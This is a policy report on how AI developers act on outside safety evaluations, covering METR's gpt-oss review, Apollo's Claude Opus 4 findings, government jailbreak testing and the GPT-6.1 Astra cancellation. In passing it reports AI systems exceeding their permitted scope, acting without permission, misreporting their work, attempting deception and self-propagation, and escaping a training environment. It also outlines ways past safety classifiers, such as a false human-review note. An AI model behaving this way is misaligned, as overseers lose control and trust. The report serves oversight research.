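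| Case | What the developer did | Evidence that an outside finding caused it |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss, 2025 | Improved its tests before release | Strong |
| ChatGPT Agent security, 2025 | Fixed two flaws after release | Strong |
| Misuse filters at OpenAI and Anthropic, 2025 | Fixed weaknesses before and after release | Strong, but few fixes have dates |
| ChatGPT Agent biology, 2025 | Added safeguards at launch | Partial |
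| Claude Opus 4, 2025 | Changed the training before release | Partial |
| GPT-6 Astra, August 2026 | Paused some of the work | None published |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | Called off the release | None published |

### Seventeen recommendations on gpt-oss

METR, SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang, as outside reviewers, checked how OpenAI had retrained gpt-oss-120b to do harm in biology and hacking. They read an early draft of OpenAI's paper, a description of the training data and records of tests on an older model that OpenAI had retrained in the same way. They also questioned OpenAI's researchers for an hour.

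METR made 17 recommendations and called six of them urgent. It reported that OpenAI counted nine of the 17 as adopted. METR's own count, by type, comes to eight:

| Type of recommendation | Urgent ones implemented | All implemented |
|---|---|---|
| Bringing out the model's dangerous abilities | 4 of 4 | 5 of 7 |
| Additional tests | 1 of 1 | 2 of 6 |
| Protective measures | None made | 0 of 1 |
| Other information | 0 of 1 | 1 of 3 |
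| Total | 5 of 6 | 8 of 17 |

The difference of one is probably METR's urgent request for clear risk thresholds. OpenAI listed it as implemented, while METR considered it only partly addressed.

Several recommendations concerned ProtocolQA, a test of whether a model can work out what went wrong in a laboratory procedure. OpenAI's earlier model o3 had beaten the experts' scores on three of four biology tests, all except ProtocolQA, so the result on this test could help decide whether a model counted as "High" capability, the level at which OpenAI's safety framework requires strong safeguards. METR asked OpenAI to check the test and to train the model on similar material. OpenAI corrected a version that had overestimated performance, reran all the models, and added training examples in which o3 had deliberately inserted errors into biology procedures. It also introduced a new 156-question test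 based on procedures that are not available online.

There is strong evidence that METR's recommendations caused the changes, because OpenAI told METR which ones it had adopted and METR checked the published paper. However, a recommendation listed as "implemented" may have been only partly adopted. OpenAI wrote that it had added graphs showing how scores rise with more attempts for both biology and hacking tests. METR found such graphs for only one test in the paper, but still gave OpenAI credit for the recommendation.

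OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) gives totals for all the reviewers together. OpenAI acted on 11 of 22 recommendations, including 9 of 12 urgent ones, and explained why it had refused the other three urgent ones:

- Reviewers wanted every test to use the best of several attempts. OpenAI had partly done this elsewhere and expected little gain from repeating everything.
- Reviewers wanted OpenAI to drop ProtocolQA from its risk thresholds because the test covers real laboratory problems imperfectly. OpenAI replied that it measured something no other test did, and that broader changes to the criteria were out of scope for this release.
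- Reviewers proposed a comparison with closed models that counted their refusals as zero, to show how much an open model could add. OpenAI replied that closed models seldom refused the harmless substitute tasks in these tests, so the comparison would reveal little.

The card does not name the reviewers behind these three. METR thought OpenAI had at least partly addressed all six urgent items METR had raised, which suggests that these three came from other reviewers. But the totals are inconsistent. If METR made 17 of the 22 recommendations, the other reviewers made five, which is too few to account for the remaining six of the 12 urgent ones. OpenAI may have merged or relabelled some items.

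The reviewers could request little that might have delayed the release. OpenAI accepted only recommendations about testing that were relevant to catastrophic risk and feasible within 14 business days, using data it could obtain. An earlier version of its guidelines had also invited suggestions for protective measures. OpenAI did not ask METR whether it should release the weights, or what a better-funded group could do with them, such as a biology start-up that retrained the model and then shared the result.

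METR also asked what test results would put a model in the "High" category. OpenAI first answered that it used "a holistic process". When METR asked again after the paper came out, OpenAI said it had set internal thresholds in advance for biological and chemical risk. It did not share the thresholds, the reasons for them or the procedure for setting them. METR had originally described how the published paper differed from the draft on this point, but OpenAI had METR remove the passage because the draft was confidential.

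OpenAI's internal safety advisers concluded that even the retrained model did not reach "High", and the company released gpt-oss on 5 August 2025. The review improved the evidence behind that decision. Without the thresholds, outsiders cannot tell what score would have stopped the release.

### Apollo's advice on Claude Opus 4

In 2025 Anthropic hired Apollo Research to test an early version of Claude Opus 4 for sabotage and deception. Apollo found that the model used strategic deception more than any other leading model it had studied. In some tests the model tried to write self-spreading computer worms, fabricate legal documents or leave hidden notes for future copies of itself. Apollo thought that these attempts would probably have failed in practice and that the model was not capable enough to cause a catastrophe this way, but it still advised Anthropic not to deploy that version publicly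 or internally.

Anthropic published the advice in the model's system card and explained that the early version was far too willing to follow harmful system prompts. A system prompt is the set of standing instructions that a business gives a model when building a product with it. Most of Apollo's tests used system prompts to tell the model to pursue a goal "at any cost". While investigating, Anthropic discovered that it had accidentally left out the only set of training examples that contained harmful system prompts. This was not the only cause, and Anthropic had to change the training in several ways to correct the behaviour. It reported that the released model very rarely acted this way.

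Anthropic therefore did not release the version Apollo had warned about. But it wrote that Apollo's findings "largely mirrored" what it had already seen in its own tests. In one test, the early version made extensive attempts to find a seller of weapons-grade nuclear material. Anthropic had good reason to change such a model without outside advice, so Apollo deserves at most part of the credit. Apollo's report may have made the work more urgent, but that is harder to establish. The effect of its advice against internal use is even harder to trace, because outsiders cannot see which versions Anthropic's staff were using.

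When Anthropic published the system card, it had no results from Apollo's tests on the final model. It concluded from similar scenarios of its own that the model's behaviour was now roughly in line with that of other released models. Anthropic's pilot report on sabotage (2025) notes that Apollo had not shared the full details of its tests, so Anthropic could not easily have repeated them. An evaluator has reason to keep its tests private, since a developer could train a model to pass them. But Apollo could have rerun the tests itself, which would have shown readers whether the changes dealt with the behaviour it had found.

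### Flaws that government testers reported

The link between outside findings and changes to releases is clearest in computer security. In July 2025 the US government's CAISI, working with OpenAI, found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that browses the web and carries out tasks for its user. In certain circumstances, the flaws could have let an attacker take control of the computer systems the agent was using and impersonate the user on websites where they had logged in.

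CAISI used its early access to OpenAI's agent to learn how the system worked, then found security flaws in the released product. It initially thought that OpenAI's other protections made the flaws useless to attackers, but it then combined the flaws with an attack that hijacked the agent, and the whole sequence worked about half the time. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the company fixed the flaws within one business day of CAISI's report. There is little doubt that CAISI caused the change, because the flaws were previously unknown and the fix addressed them directly. The fix protected existing users but had no effect on the release.

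From May 2025, the AI Security Institute attacked the safeguards against biological misuse that OpenAI was preparing for ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. OpenAI gave it prototypes, versions of the models with some guardrails removed, and the written reasoning of the models that monitor conversations for misuse. The two teams met about once a week. The institute produced more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. Some of the faults it found let harmful inputs or outputs through without triggering moderation. OpenAI responded to some reports by repairing the product and to others by retraining filters or changing how it enforced its rules.

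This work continued through the release of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August. OpenAI does not date the individual fixes, so readers cannot tell which ones it made before each launch.

Anthropic gave both institutes early versions of its "constitutional classifiers", filters that detect attempts to get around a model's protections. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that testers could bypass the filters entirely by adding a false note that a person had reviewed the material. Anthropic patched this weakness. Testers also found a universal jailbreak that disguised harmful exchanges in a form the filters did not recognise, and Anthropic redesigned its safeguards in response to address the whole class of attack. The institutes tested the filters on Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 before release. Anthropic says they found weaknesses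 both before and after deployment, but does not say when it redesigned the safeguards.

Both accounts come from companies with an interest in showing that voluntary cooperation works. The British institute, UK AISI, welcomed the accounts and said it works closely with developers to identify vulnerabilities and strengthen safeguards. OpenAI reported that the institute considered the company's safeguards substantially stronger than before. By the end, testers needed sophisticated techniques and set off many moderation alerts while developing an attack, so a real attacker would probably have lost their account before succeeding.

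Outside evaluators have not confirmed every claimed fix. The AI Security Institute could not verify GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards. OpenAI said its own campaigns with outside testers had shown that the final version blocked every serious jailbreak verified in those campaigns. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) objected that this left the public with only OpenAI's word.

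Anthropic later withheld Claude Mythos 5.1 from the institute's pre-release testing. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* pointed out that a later review could still find problems, but too late for Anthropic to change the safeguards before launch.

### Safeguards added at launch

Some findings show that a product needs protections it would otherwise lack. In July 2025 OpenAI decided to treat ChatGPT Agent as "High" capability in biology and chemistry, which triggered the extra safeguards in its framework. SecureBio had tested the agent without its usual refusals. The agent correctly answered four of ten very difficult questions that depended on searching the scientific literature, compared with an average of 1.5 for o3. It also partly succeeded in a simulated attempt to obtain a pathogen by evading controls. SecureBio concluded that the agent's ability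 to find and combine sources would be particularly useful to a malicious user, although it performed at about o3's level on tasks that did not require this ability.

SecureBio's findings supported OpenAI's decision, but so did OpenAI's own test results and the opinions of seven other experts who had each spent three to five hours with the agent. OpenAI acknowledged that it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm. It said the decision was a precaution, because its earlier models were already close to the threshold and this one was slightly better. SecureBio's findings probably contributed to the decision, but OpenAI might well have made it without them.

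Outsiders can also help build a safeguard without first reporting a fault. Anthropic and the US National Nuclear Security Administration developed a filter for detecting nuclear misuse, and Anthropic has used it on Claude conversations, according to the company's *Developing nuclear safeguards for AI through public-private partnership*. The agency clearly influenced Claude's safeguards, but a joint project is weak evidence of how a developer responds to unwelcome results.

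### Who stopped GPT-6.1 Astra?

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not go ahead with the planned October release of its model GPT-6.1 Astra. *ChatGPT maker OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns* (Irish Times, 2026) and *OpenAI cancels release of newest model due to safety concerns* (Khaleej Times, 2026) described this as a cancellation, while *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) described it as a delay.

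The reports agree that the concerns came from inside OpenAI. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model was less "lazy" but fell short on staying within its authority and on accurately telling users what it had done. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, the model sometimes continued a task without asking permission, or relied on external tools when this was unsafe. Beaumont wrote that OpenAI's own researchers had raised the concerns. None of these reports describes an outside evaluator as having a part in the decision. Outsiders may have tested the model privately, but there is no public evidence that they did.

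The AI Security Institute published a critical study on the same day, but it covered the previous model, GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had launched on 3 September. The study is therefore weak evidence that the institute influenced the decision. The institute ran GPT-6 Astra through simulated security tests with its cyber filters off. In 29.2% of runs, the model completed a supply chain attack outside the permitted scope, by planting malicious code in software that other people rely on. The figure was 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for GPT-5.5. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that the model often asked for permission, received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement, and sometimes took this as approval. The institute warned that the model might have behaved differently because it noticed signs of a simulation.

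These results closely resemble the fault Jain described in GPT-6.1 Astra. The institute's work may have helped OpenAI recognise the problem in the newer model, though nothing published shows that it did.

OpenAI treated the two models differently. The institute had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release, and *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra*, an assessment by the analyst firm Futurum Group, describes the out-of-scope attacks alongside OpenAI's own safety results. OpenAI therefore probably knew about the attacks when it launched the model. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that OpenAI first gave access to a limited set of organisations. The institute's findings may have contributed to that caution, but OpenAI had also announced that the model had reached the "critical" level for cybersecurity, which may explain it too. In its safety overview, OpenAI said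 it had significantly strengthened protections against harmful cyber actions, whether they originated with the user or the model itself.

OpenAI released one model despite an outside finding of unauthorised behaviour, and less than four weeks later held back another, GPT-6.1 Astra, after similar findings of its own. It may have had good reason to treat them differently. Astra was more deceptive than its predecessor in internal tests, according to The Irish Times. Safeguards that block a cyberattack cannot make a model report its work honestly. Circumstances had also changed. A different OpenAI model had escaped its offline training environment on 20 September, and the company had paused training of its most advanced models and was apologising for its agents' intrusion into Australian government websites.

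OpenAI had slowed its work once before. On 10 August, Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reported that OpenAI had paused parts of its work on Astra but still intended to release the model. Axios thought this might be the first public example of a leading developer slowing a model specifically because of cyber concerns. OpenAI had received METR and Redwood's first report on the Hugging Face attack nine days earlier. The report may have contributed to the pause, but the attack alone was reason enough to pause, and the dates don't show whether the report played a part.

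Academics welcomed the September decision but wanted more information about it. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out* (2026), Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford argued that such choices should not depend solely on a company's voluntary process. Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, noted that OpenAI had not released enough information to show how likely the model was to cause harm. Outsiders therefore can't judge whether OpenAI applied a consistent standard or was reacting to an unusually bad month.

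### Why are fixes easier to win than delays?

A fix usually lets the release go ahead, so the evaluator and the developer both get something they want. A delay costs the developer sales and may let a rival launch first. An engineering team can often repair a filter on its own, but senior managers usually have to agree to postpone a major product.

The evidence for a fix is also harder to dispute than the evidence for a delay. CAISI could demonstrate an attack that worked half the time, and OpenAI could repeat it to check whether the repair worked. The case for a delay normally rests on a prediction about what a model will do in the world. Anthropic could reply that Apollo's scenarios were artificial and its prompts encouraged bad behaviour, and OpenAI could point out that the AI Security Institute had switched off filters designed to stop the attacks. Both objections are fair and give a developer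 grounds to proceed.

An evaluator who wants a delay also needs an agreed risk threshold that the model has crossed. METR asked OpenAI for such a threshold in the gpt-oss review and did not get one. It could still persuade OpenAI to correct a biology test, because that did not require agreeing on how much risk was acceptable. The review's short deadline also favoured fixes over a delay.

Published accounts probably exaggerate how much more often outside findings lead to repairs than to delays. Companies have reason to publicise repairs, but outsiders would not notice if a developer postponed an unannounced launch by a week to satisfy an evaluator. US restrictions on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 are a separate case because they involved the government.

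Fixes can also be too narrow. Barez warned that training a model to do better on the tests that exposed a problem may not fix the underlying cause. Evaluators could guard against this by asking for a retest on new scenarios before release. A retest takes days or weeks, so it burdens the developer much less than an open-ended delay. A retest would have been useful for Claude Opus 4, because Apollo's original concern was serious enough that it advised against any deployment.

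## How often do developers act on outside findings?

Between March 2023 and August 2026, outside evaluators published 179 findings of significant safety risk in leading AI models. In 25 cases, about one in seven, the developer publicly described a specific and proportionate fix and credited the finding. These figures come from *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, a November 2026 study by Stephen Casper, Kunal Singh, Max Kamachee and Jonas Raedler, published by Harvard's Belfer Center. The study covers far more cases than the few well-documented repairs, but it includes only fixes that developers made public, and they may have fixed many more problems without announcing it.

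### From 449 reports to 179 significant findings

The researchers collected 449 reports by government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations, and identified 1,120 distinct findings in them. They narrowed the set in two steps before looking for responses.

| Stage | Findings | Share of previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| All distinct findings | 1,120 | |
| Adverse findings | 211 | 19% |
| Adverse findings that met the criteria for significant risk | 179 | 85% |
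| Significant findings with a specific and proportionate public response | 25 | 14% |

To count as adverse, a finding had to rest on evidence about an identifiable model or developer and describe a credible safety hazard by the standards of the developers' own safety frameworks. The 909 findings that dropped out were therefore not all reassuring, because a worrying result would not have counted if it concerned an unnamed model or a harm that the frameworks do not cover. The researchers set their criteria for significant risk in advance, which made it harder to favour cases that developers had neglected.

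To count, a response had to include a specific mitigation, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a limit on access, that the company publicly documented and explicitly attributed to the finding. OpenAI's repair of the two flaws that CAISI found in ChatGPT Agent seems to qualify, because OpenAI said what it had fixed and who had reported it. Anthropic's retraining of Claude Opus 4 is harder to classify, because Anthropic did not credit Apollo alone.

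The other 154 significant findings, or 86.0%, had no such response. That group could include very different situations:

- The developer did nothing.
- It fixed the problem without telling the public.
- It announced a fix without crediting the evaluator.
- It responded publicly, but too vaguely or weakly to meet the standard.
- It had a good reason not to act, for instance because it was about to retire the model.

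Simple counts also give a jailbreak that works on every dangerous request the same weight as a much narrower fault. Some findings were recent, and developers had less than four months to respond to anything published in August 2026 before the study came out.

The overall rate is a poor guide to how often any single company responds. A rate of 14% could mean that every developer responds to one finding in seven, or that one developer responds often and the others almost never.

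### How many problems did developers fix quietly?

If developers secretly fixed a share *q* of the 154 findings, the true rate of response would be (25 + 154*q*) ÷ 179. The result depends heavily on *q*:

| Share of the 154 fixed quietly | Total fixed, out of 179 | True rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25 | 14% |
| 20% | about 56 | 31% |
| 50% | 102 | 57% |
| 80% | about 148 | 83% |

Most of the significant findings led to a fix only if developers fixed at least 65 of the 154 (42%) without announcing it.

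Nobody outside the companies knows what share of third-party findings developers act on, but there are reasons to think it is well above zero. Patricia Paskov of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute told NPR that evaluations can inform a cycle of testing, fixes and more testing before a developer decides on a release. A company may make dozens of small fixes in such a cycle and summarize them in one sentence of a system card. It may also choose not to disclose a jailbreak it has fixed, because a description could help attackers find a variant.

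It is less likely that developers act on a very high share of outside findings. Companies benefit from publicising repairs, as OpenAI and Anthropic did after their work with government testers. Some findings also have no quick remedy. A developer can patch a filter in a day, but nobody knows how to reliably stop a model from noticing that it is being tested.

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, an earlier study by Wang, Huang and colleagues, had the same difficulty with secrecy. The researchers scored 16 companies on promises they had made to the US government, mostly in 2023. They used 30 yes-or-no indicators and gave a point for each one where they found enough evidence in the company's own publications. The average score was 54%, and OpenAI had the highest at 83%. On protecting model weights from theft, 11 companies scored zero. At least some of them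 probably had relevant security, and the researchers acknowledged that companies may keep a promise without publishing evidence of it, sometimes for security reasons.

But Wang and colleagues also argued that companies could probably disclose more without harming their finances, reputation or security. Developers could probably also say more about how they respond to evaluators. For example, a developer can say that it retrained a filter after a particular report without explaining how to defeat the old one.

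The study omits problems that never appeared in a public report, so the true rate could be higher or lower. Suppose evaluators privately reported another 100 significant problems, and developers fixed 80 of them before release. Even if developers had fixed none of the 154, the overall rate would rise from 14% to 38%. If they had fixed only 10 of the 100 and used their contracts to keep the other 90 from becoming public, the rate would fall to 13%.

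Some of the 25 documented responses may have failed. A company can announce a new safeguard that doesn't work, and outsiders cannot always check it. They could not check GPT-5.5's final cyber safeguards, for example.

The Belfer Center researchers concluded only that there is limited public evidence that developers consistently respond in ways outsiders can attribute and verify. The study doesn't show that developers ignore 86% of serious findings. Still, the lack of public evidence is a serious weakness, because a customer or regulator who reads about a dangerous flaw usually cannot find out whether the developer fixed it.

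The researchers also documented effects on policy for 40 of the 211 adverse findings, or 19%. Only one of the 40 involved binding action. Officials may use a finding without citing it, so the true number could be higher. The researchers are less likely to have missed binding action, because governments usually publish their laws and orders.

### Findings that developers did not ask for

The study's totals combine tests that developers arranged with tests that they did not, and developers have more control over the first kind. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), OpenAI lets evaluators publish without its approval if they independently test a model that is already public. This covers academics who test a released model as ordinary customers, but evaluators with early access have needed OpenAI's approval, as METR did.

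The documented response rate is probably higher for tests that developers arranged. An invited evaluator reports directly to staff who can fix the problem, often before release, and the developer can credit the evaluator in the system card it is already writing. An uninvited academic may publish months later, when the company is about to replace the model. But a higher rate would not prove that invited testing works better, because the developer chose the evaluator and the questions and may have blocked findings it did not intend to act on.

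Developers mostly report their own evaluations. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traced 519 evaluations cited in 75 system cards and found that 68% were internal, which leaves roughly 165 outside evaluations, or about two per card. The same few outside evaluators appeared across developers, and some had funding from companies they helped to evaluate. Readers who rely on system cards will therefore see little of the outside work that developers did not invite.

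An investigation by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, shows how developers respond to a test they did not arrange. MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026) reports that investigators, acting on a senator's request, covertly tested Claude, Gemini, Grok and ChatGPT in spring 2026. They gave two of the platforms, chosen at random, a scenario about a bomb and the other two a scenario about an attack on the electrical grid. All four refused some requests or took other protective steps, such as suspending an account, but the investigators still obtained usable information from each in less than 12 hours.

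All four companies sent written replies describing their work to strengthen safeguards. A general reply like this would meet the Belfer standard only if it named a specific change and linked it to the GAO's findings. Anthropic pointed out that there were too few trials for statistical significance, and the GAO agreed. OpenAI said ChatGPT had refused many requests or offered safer answers, and asked where the details in the attack plans had come from. The GAO answered that ChatGPT had ultimately supplied information that someone could use in an attack.

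The public report omits the prompts and the methods that defeated the safeguards. This protects the public from copycats, but it also prevents other researchers from repeating the tests to see whether the companies have fixed anything.

### Do safety frameworks commit developers to act?

Outsiders could judge developers' responses to findings more easily if developers said in advance which results would lead to which actions. Safety frameworks could do this, but most are too vague. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 developers' frameworks against 65 criteria based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The researchers worked at SaferAI, which assesses how AI companies manage risk. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, followed by OpenAI at 33%. The median was 18%, and Cohere scored lowest at 8%.

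Stelling and colleagues concluded that the commitments made it difficult to predict a company's decisions or to tell afterwards whether it had kept them. They looked for three linked elements: the most risk the company will accept, a measurable warning sign, and the level of protection required once that sign appears. All 12 developers scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept. Developers often set thresholds using words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without giving a way to measure them.

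Suppose an evaluator finds that a model makes novices twice as likely to complete a step in producing a dangerous virus. If the company's framework requires stronger safeguards when a model provides "severe" help, the company can accept the result and still deny that the help is severe. Most of the frameworks also used phrases like "may consider" for important steps such as pausing development, so a company could keep developing a model that had crossed its threshold.

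The frameworks were better on procedure. Six developers scored 75% for explaining how they decide whether to proceed with a model, although the study found that it was often unclear who had the final say or a veto. Outsiders may therefore know which committee will read a finding but not what result would lead it to act.

A company can also change its thresholds. xAI's draft framework set specific limits on dangerous capabilities. In July 2025, xAI released Grok 4, which exceeded the draft's limits on hacking tests, and in August it published a final framework without those limits. The timing doesn't prove that xAI removed them because of Grok 4, but an evaluator who later reported the model's hacking skills could no longer cite a limit that xAI had promised to respect.

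All 12 developers scored zero on promising not to interfere with outside evaluators' reports. Some have since signed contracts that limit their control over these reports, as Anthropic did with METR and OpenAI did with Apollo.

These scores rate companies' written frameworks, not their behaviour. A company may act on findings more reliably than its framework requires, or it may break a clear promise. The standard was also deliberately demanding, because it came from industries with decades of experience. SaferAI had helped write one of the frameworks it scored, that of the Emirati company G42, which came third with 24%. Anthropic replaced its framework in February 2026, after the assessment.

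Immature science only partly explains the low scores. A developer that matched the best commitment any of the 12 developers had already made on each criterion would score 54%, three times the median.

The vagueness also affects the Belfer count, because its researchers used the frameworks to decide which findings were credible hazards. Where a framework defined a risk loosely, the researchers had to decide for themselves what counted as a hazard. Nine of the 12 frameworks that Stelling and colleagues assessed also covered only two to four types of risk, such as hacking or biological weapons, so other harms probably had less chance of entering the count, however well evaluators had documented them.

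### Who should have to prove what?

Some critics in the AI safety community argue that a developer should have to prove its work is safe before continuing, because experts disagree about how dangerous advanced AI could become and some believe it could cause human extinction. They object that outside testing lets the developer continue unless someone else can show that a particular model is dangerous. This puts the burden of proof on the public, or on evaluators acting for it, who often have only a couple of weeks to test a model and depend on the developer for access.

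The critics also think evaluators make developers look safer than they are. Developers openly want outside testing to provide some reassurance. The Frontier Model Forum writes that outside assessments may help "confirm or build confidence in safety claims", and OpenAI says it invites outside experts partly to foster trust in its tests and safeguards. If an evaluator's involvement builds trust but its findings cannot stop a release, the developer benefits from the test whatever the result.

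This concern is greatest when the public learns only that a test took place. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) describes an option in which evaluators would disclose the developer's name and the purpose and dates of a review, but none of the findings. It says this would provide assurance only "to a limited extent". The assurance may be even weaker than that, since the announcement would look the same whether the evaluator found nothing or something alarming. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns that a poorly designed system could "do more to protect AI companies than people".

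Another worry is that voluntary testing will replace regulation. In September 2026 President Trump presented a document in which six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, promised to work with an outside auditor or evaluator. NPR reported that the document was a sign that the government would not regulate AI for now.

Evaluators can reply that they did not create this burden, because where the law doesn't require proof of safety, a developer can release a model whether or not anyone tests it. Without tests, the public would know less. This reply would fail if testing made regulation less likely, but testing also develops methods and trains people that a regulator would need, and alarming results can prompt politicians to act. Senator Maggie Hassan, who requested the GAO's tests, responded to them by calling on Congress to pass AI safety legislation quickly.

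The objection also applies more to reassuring results than to alarming ones. Breaking a safeguard proves that it can be broken, but an evaluator who fails to break it may have faced a strong safeguard or may just have needed another week. Suppose there is a 30% chance that a model has a dangerous flaw, and a tester would find such a flaw 60% of the time. A clean result would reduce the chance only to about 15%, while finding the flaw would confirm that it exists.

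Adverse findings can also be uncertain when they concern a model's behavior rather than whether an attack works. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is very difficult to ensure that test results are informative outside the test's specific settings. Even so, such a finding gives the developer a specific problem to investigate and outsiders a question to ask.

The critics are therefore right that a clean result from a short test should offer little reassurance, and that evaluators have little power to stop a release. But evaluators' work can still be useful. The Belfer researchers could ask what developers had done about 179 significant risks only because evaluators had found and published them.

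The Belfer Center study compares AI evaluation with oversight in industries such as food, drugs and finance, and recommends formal mechanisms for access, response, repair, verification and follow-up. A duty to respond would return some of the burden of proof to developers, who would have to explain each decision not to act.

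## What happens to findings when a government runs the tests?

In June 2026 the US government forced two of Anthropic's models off the market after outside researchers found a way around a safeguard. No private evaluator has that power. That same month, officials reportedly told the government's own testing centre to stop publishing its reports. Public bodies can act on a finding more forcefully than a company would, but they also shelve and withhold results, sometimes for reasons unrelated to security.

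### What the two institutes publish

The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* says Britain founded the institute in 2023 to provide "publicly accountable evaluations". It also argues that only governments could run tests related to national security, because these require very sensitive knowledge. Public accountability is hard to combine with this kind of testing, since the results are often the hardest to publish.

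The institute, often called AISI, publishes studies of particular models, trend reports, and tools for other testers. It sends detailed reports of weak safeguards to the developer, and the public may learn of the weaknesses only if the company describes its fixes. Some other results stay internal for months. AISI's published analysis of hacking skills in open-weight models, which anyone can download, drew partly on internal tests from 2025.

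Outsiders cannot always find out which models the institute has tested. When asked in a parliamentary question in January 2026 whether the institute had received the latest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta before release, the minister responsible answered that the government does not give "a running commentary" on models being tested (Narayan, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence*). If the institute publishes nothing about a model, it may not have tested the model, or it may have found something it prefers to keep private.

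Members of Parliament have also had trouble meeting the institute. In *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, Byrne (2026) complained that his committee's request for a meeting had gone unconfirmed for almost two months. The committee was studying AI and the workforce, so the delay isn't evidence that the institute was hiding test results.

The institute has published at least one finding that embarrassed it. During a routine hacking test in 2026, AI agents under its supervision took sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. The institute identified no real-world harm from the agents, which ran on Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026).

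The American centre, CAISI, has published reports on Chinese models, including several by DeepSeek. In one, NIST described Kimi K2 Thinking as the most capable Chinese model at its release, though behind leading American ones. CAISI can download open-weight models like these and test them without the developer's help. It needs the company's cooperation to test an American model before release, and the company often announces the result.

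| Subject of the tests | Who published the result | When |
|---|---|---|
| Original Mythos model | AISI | 6 days after Anthropic announced it |
| Kimi K3 | AISI and CAISI | 7 days after release |
| GPT-6 Astra | AISI | 25 days after launch |
| Fable 5's old and new safeguards | Anthropic, summarising CAISI's view | The day the US lifted its restrictions |

Neither institute certifies models as safe, and neither has a general power to make a company submit a model. The British institute considers the science too immature to certify safety. In the US, President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 encourages developers to give the government early access but expressly avoids creating a licensing system, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026).

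A certificate would also require an agreed test. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, told the Associated Press (*Staff at the US center for AI safety*) that there is no standard process for testing how safely AI agents act, even on a task like booking a flight. A tester who checks only the booking may miss a serious mistake the agent made along the way. Funding also limits the American centre, which receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget.

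### The finding behind the Fable 5 restrictions

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share an underlying model, on 9 June. Fable 5 had strong safeguards for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to trusted partners in Project Glasswing, a programme for defending computer systems.

On 12 June the government barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from using either model. The company could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. The order contained no specific details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

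The finding came from researchers at Amazon, not from a government test. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says they found a way to make Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the vulnerability. CyberScoop reported that Amazon's work had alarmed the administration.

Anthropic argued that the finding was minor because several weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities and every model it tested, including the much less capable Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit. This is good evidence that that particular exploit gave attackers little they could not get elsewhere, but weaker evidence about what else someone might have achieved with the method. It also comes from a company that wanted its products back on sale.

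The government had accepted more serious weaknesses in other models. AISI found universal jailbreaks for the cyber safeguards of GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI still released both. Before Fable 5's launch, the US government, AISI and private testers had spent a total of thousands of hours attacking its safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak. The government may have reacted more strongly because the model behind Fable 5, Mythos 5, was more dangerous. Anthropic considered Mythos 5 better than any other model at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, so a way past Fable 5's safeguards could have mattered more.

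Anthropic trained a new filter that stopped Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases but also blocked harmless coding requests more often. CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". If that is accurate, CAISI's view of the old safeguards is hard to reconcile with the decision to ban the model.

The government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the restrictions on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5 four days later. Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* quotes Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick as writing that officials had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5". This approval sounds much like the licensing the executive order had ruled out. The Brennan Center (2026), a legal policy institute, called the ban chaotic and suggested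 it might preview how the administration would regulate AI.

The episode also exposed the lack of an agreed scale for judging jailbreaks. Anthropic has proposed one, developed with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, that would score each jailbreak on four points:

- how much it adds to what existing tools can do
- how many kinds of attack it helps with
- how little effort an attacker needs to use it
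- how easily someone could discover it.

Amazon's method would score low on the first two points, based on Anthropic's evidence. A shared scale could make decisions more predictable, but governments may not want companies to decide how much weight each point gets.

### The order to stop publishing

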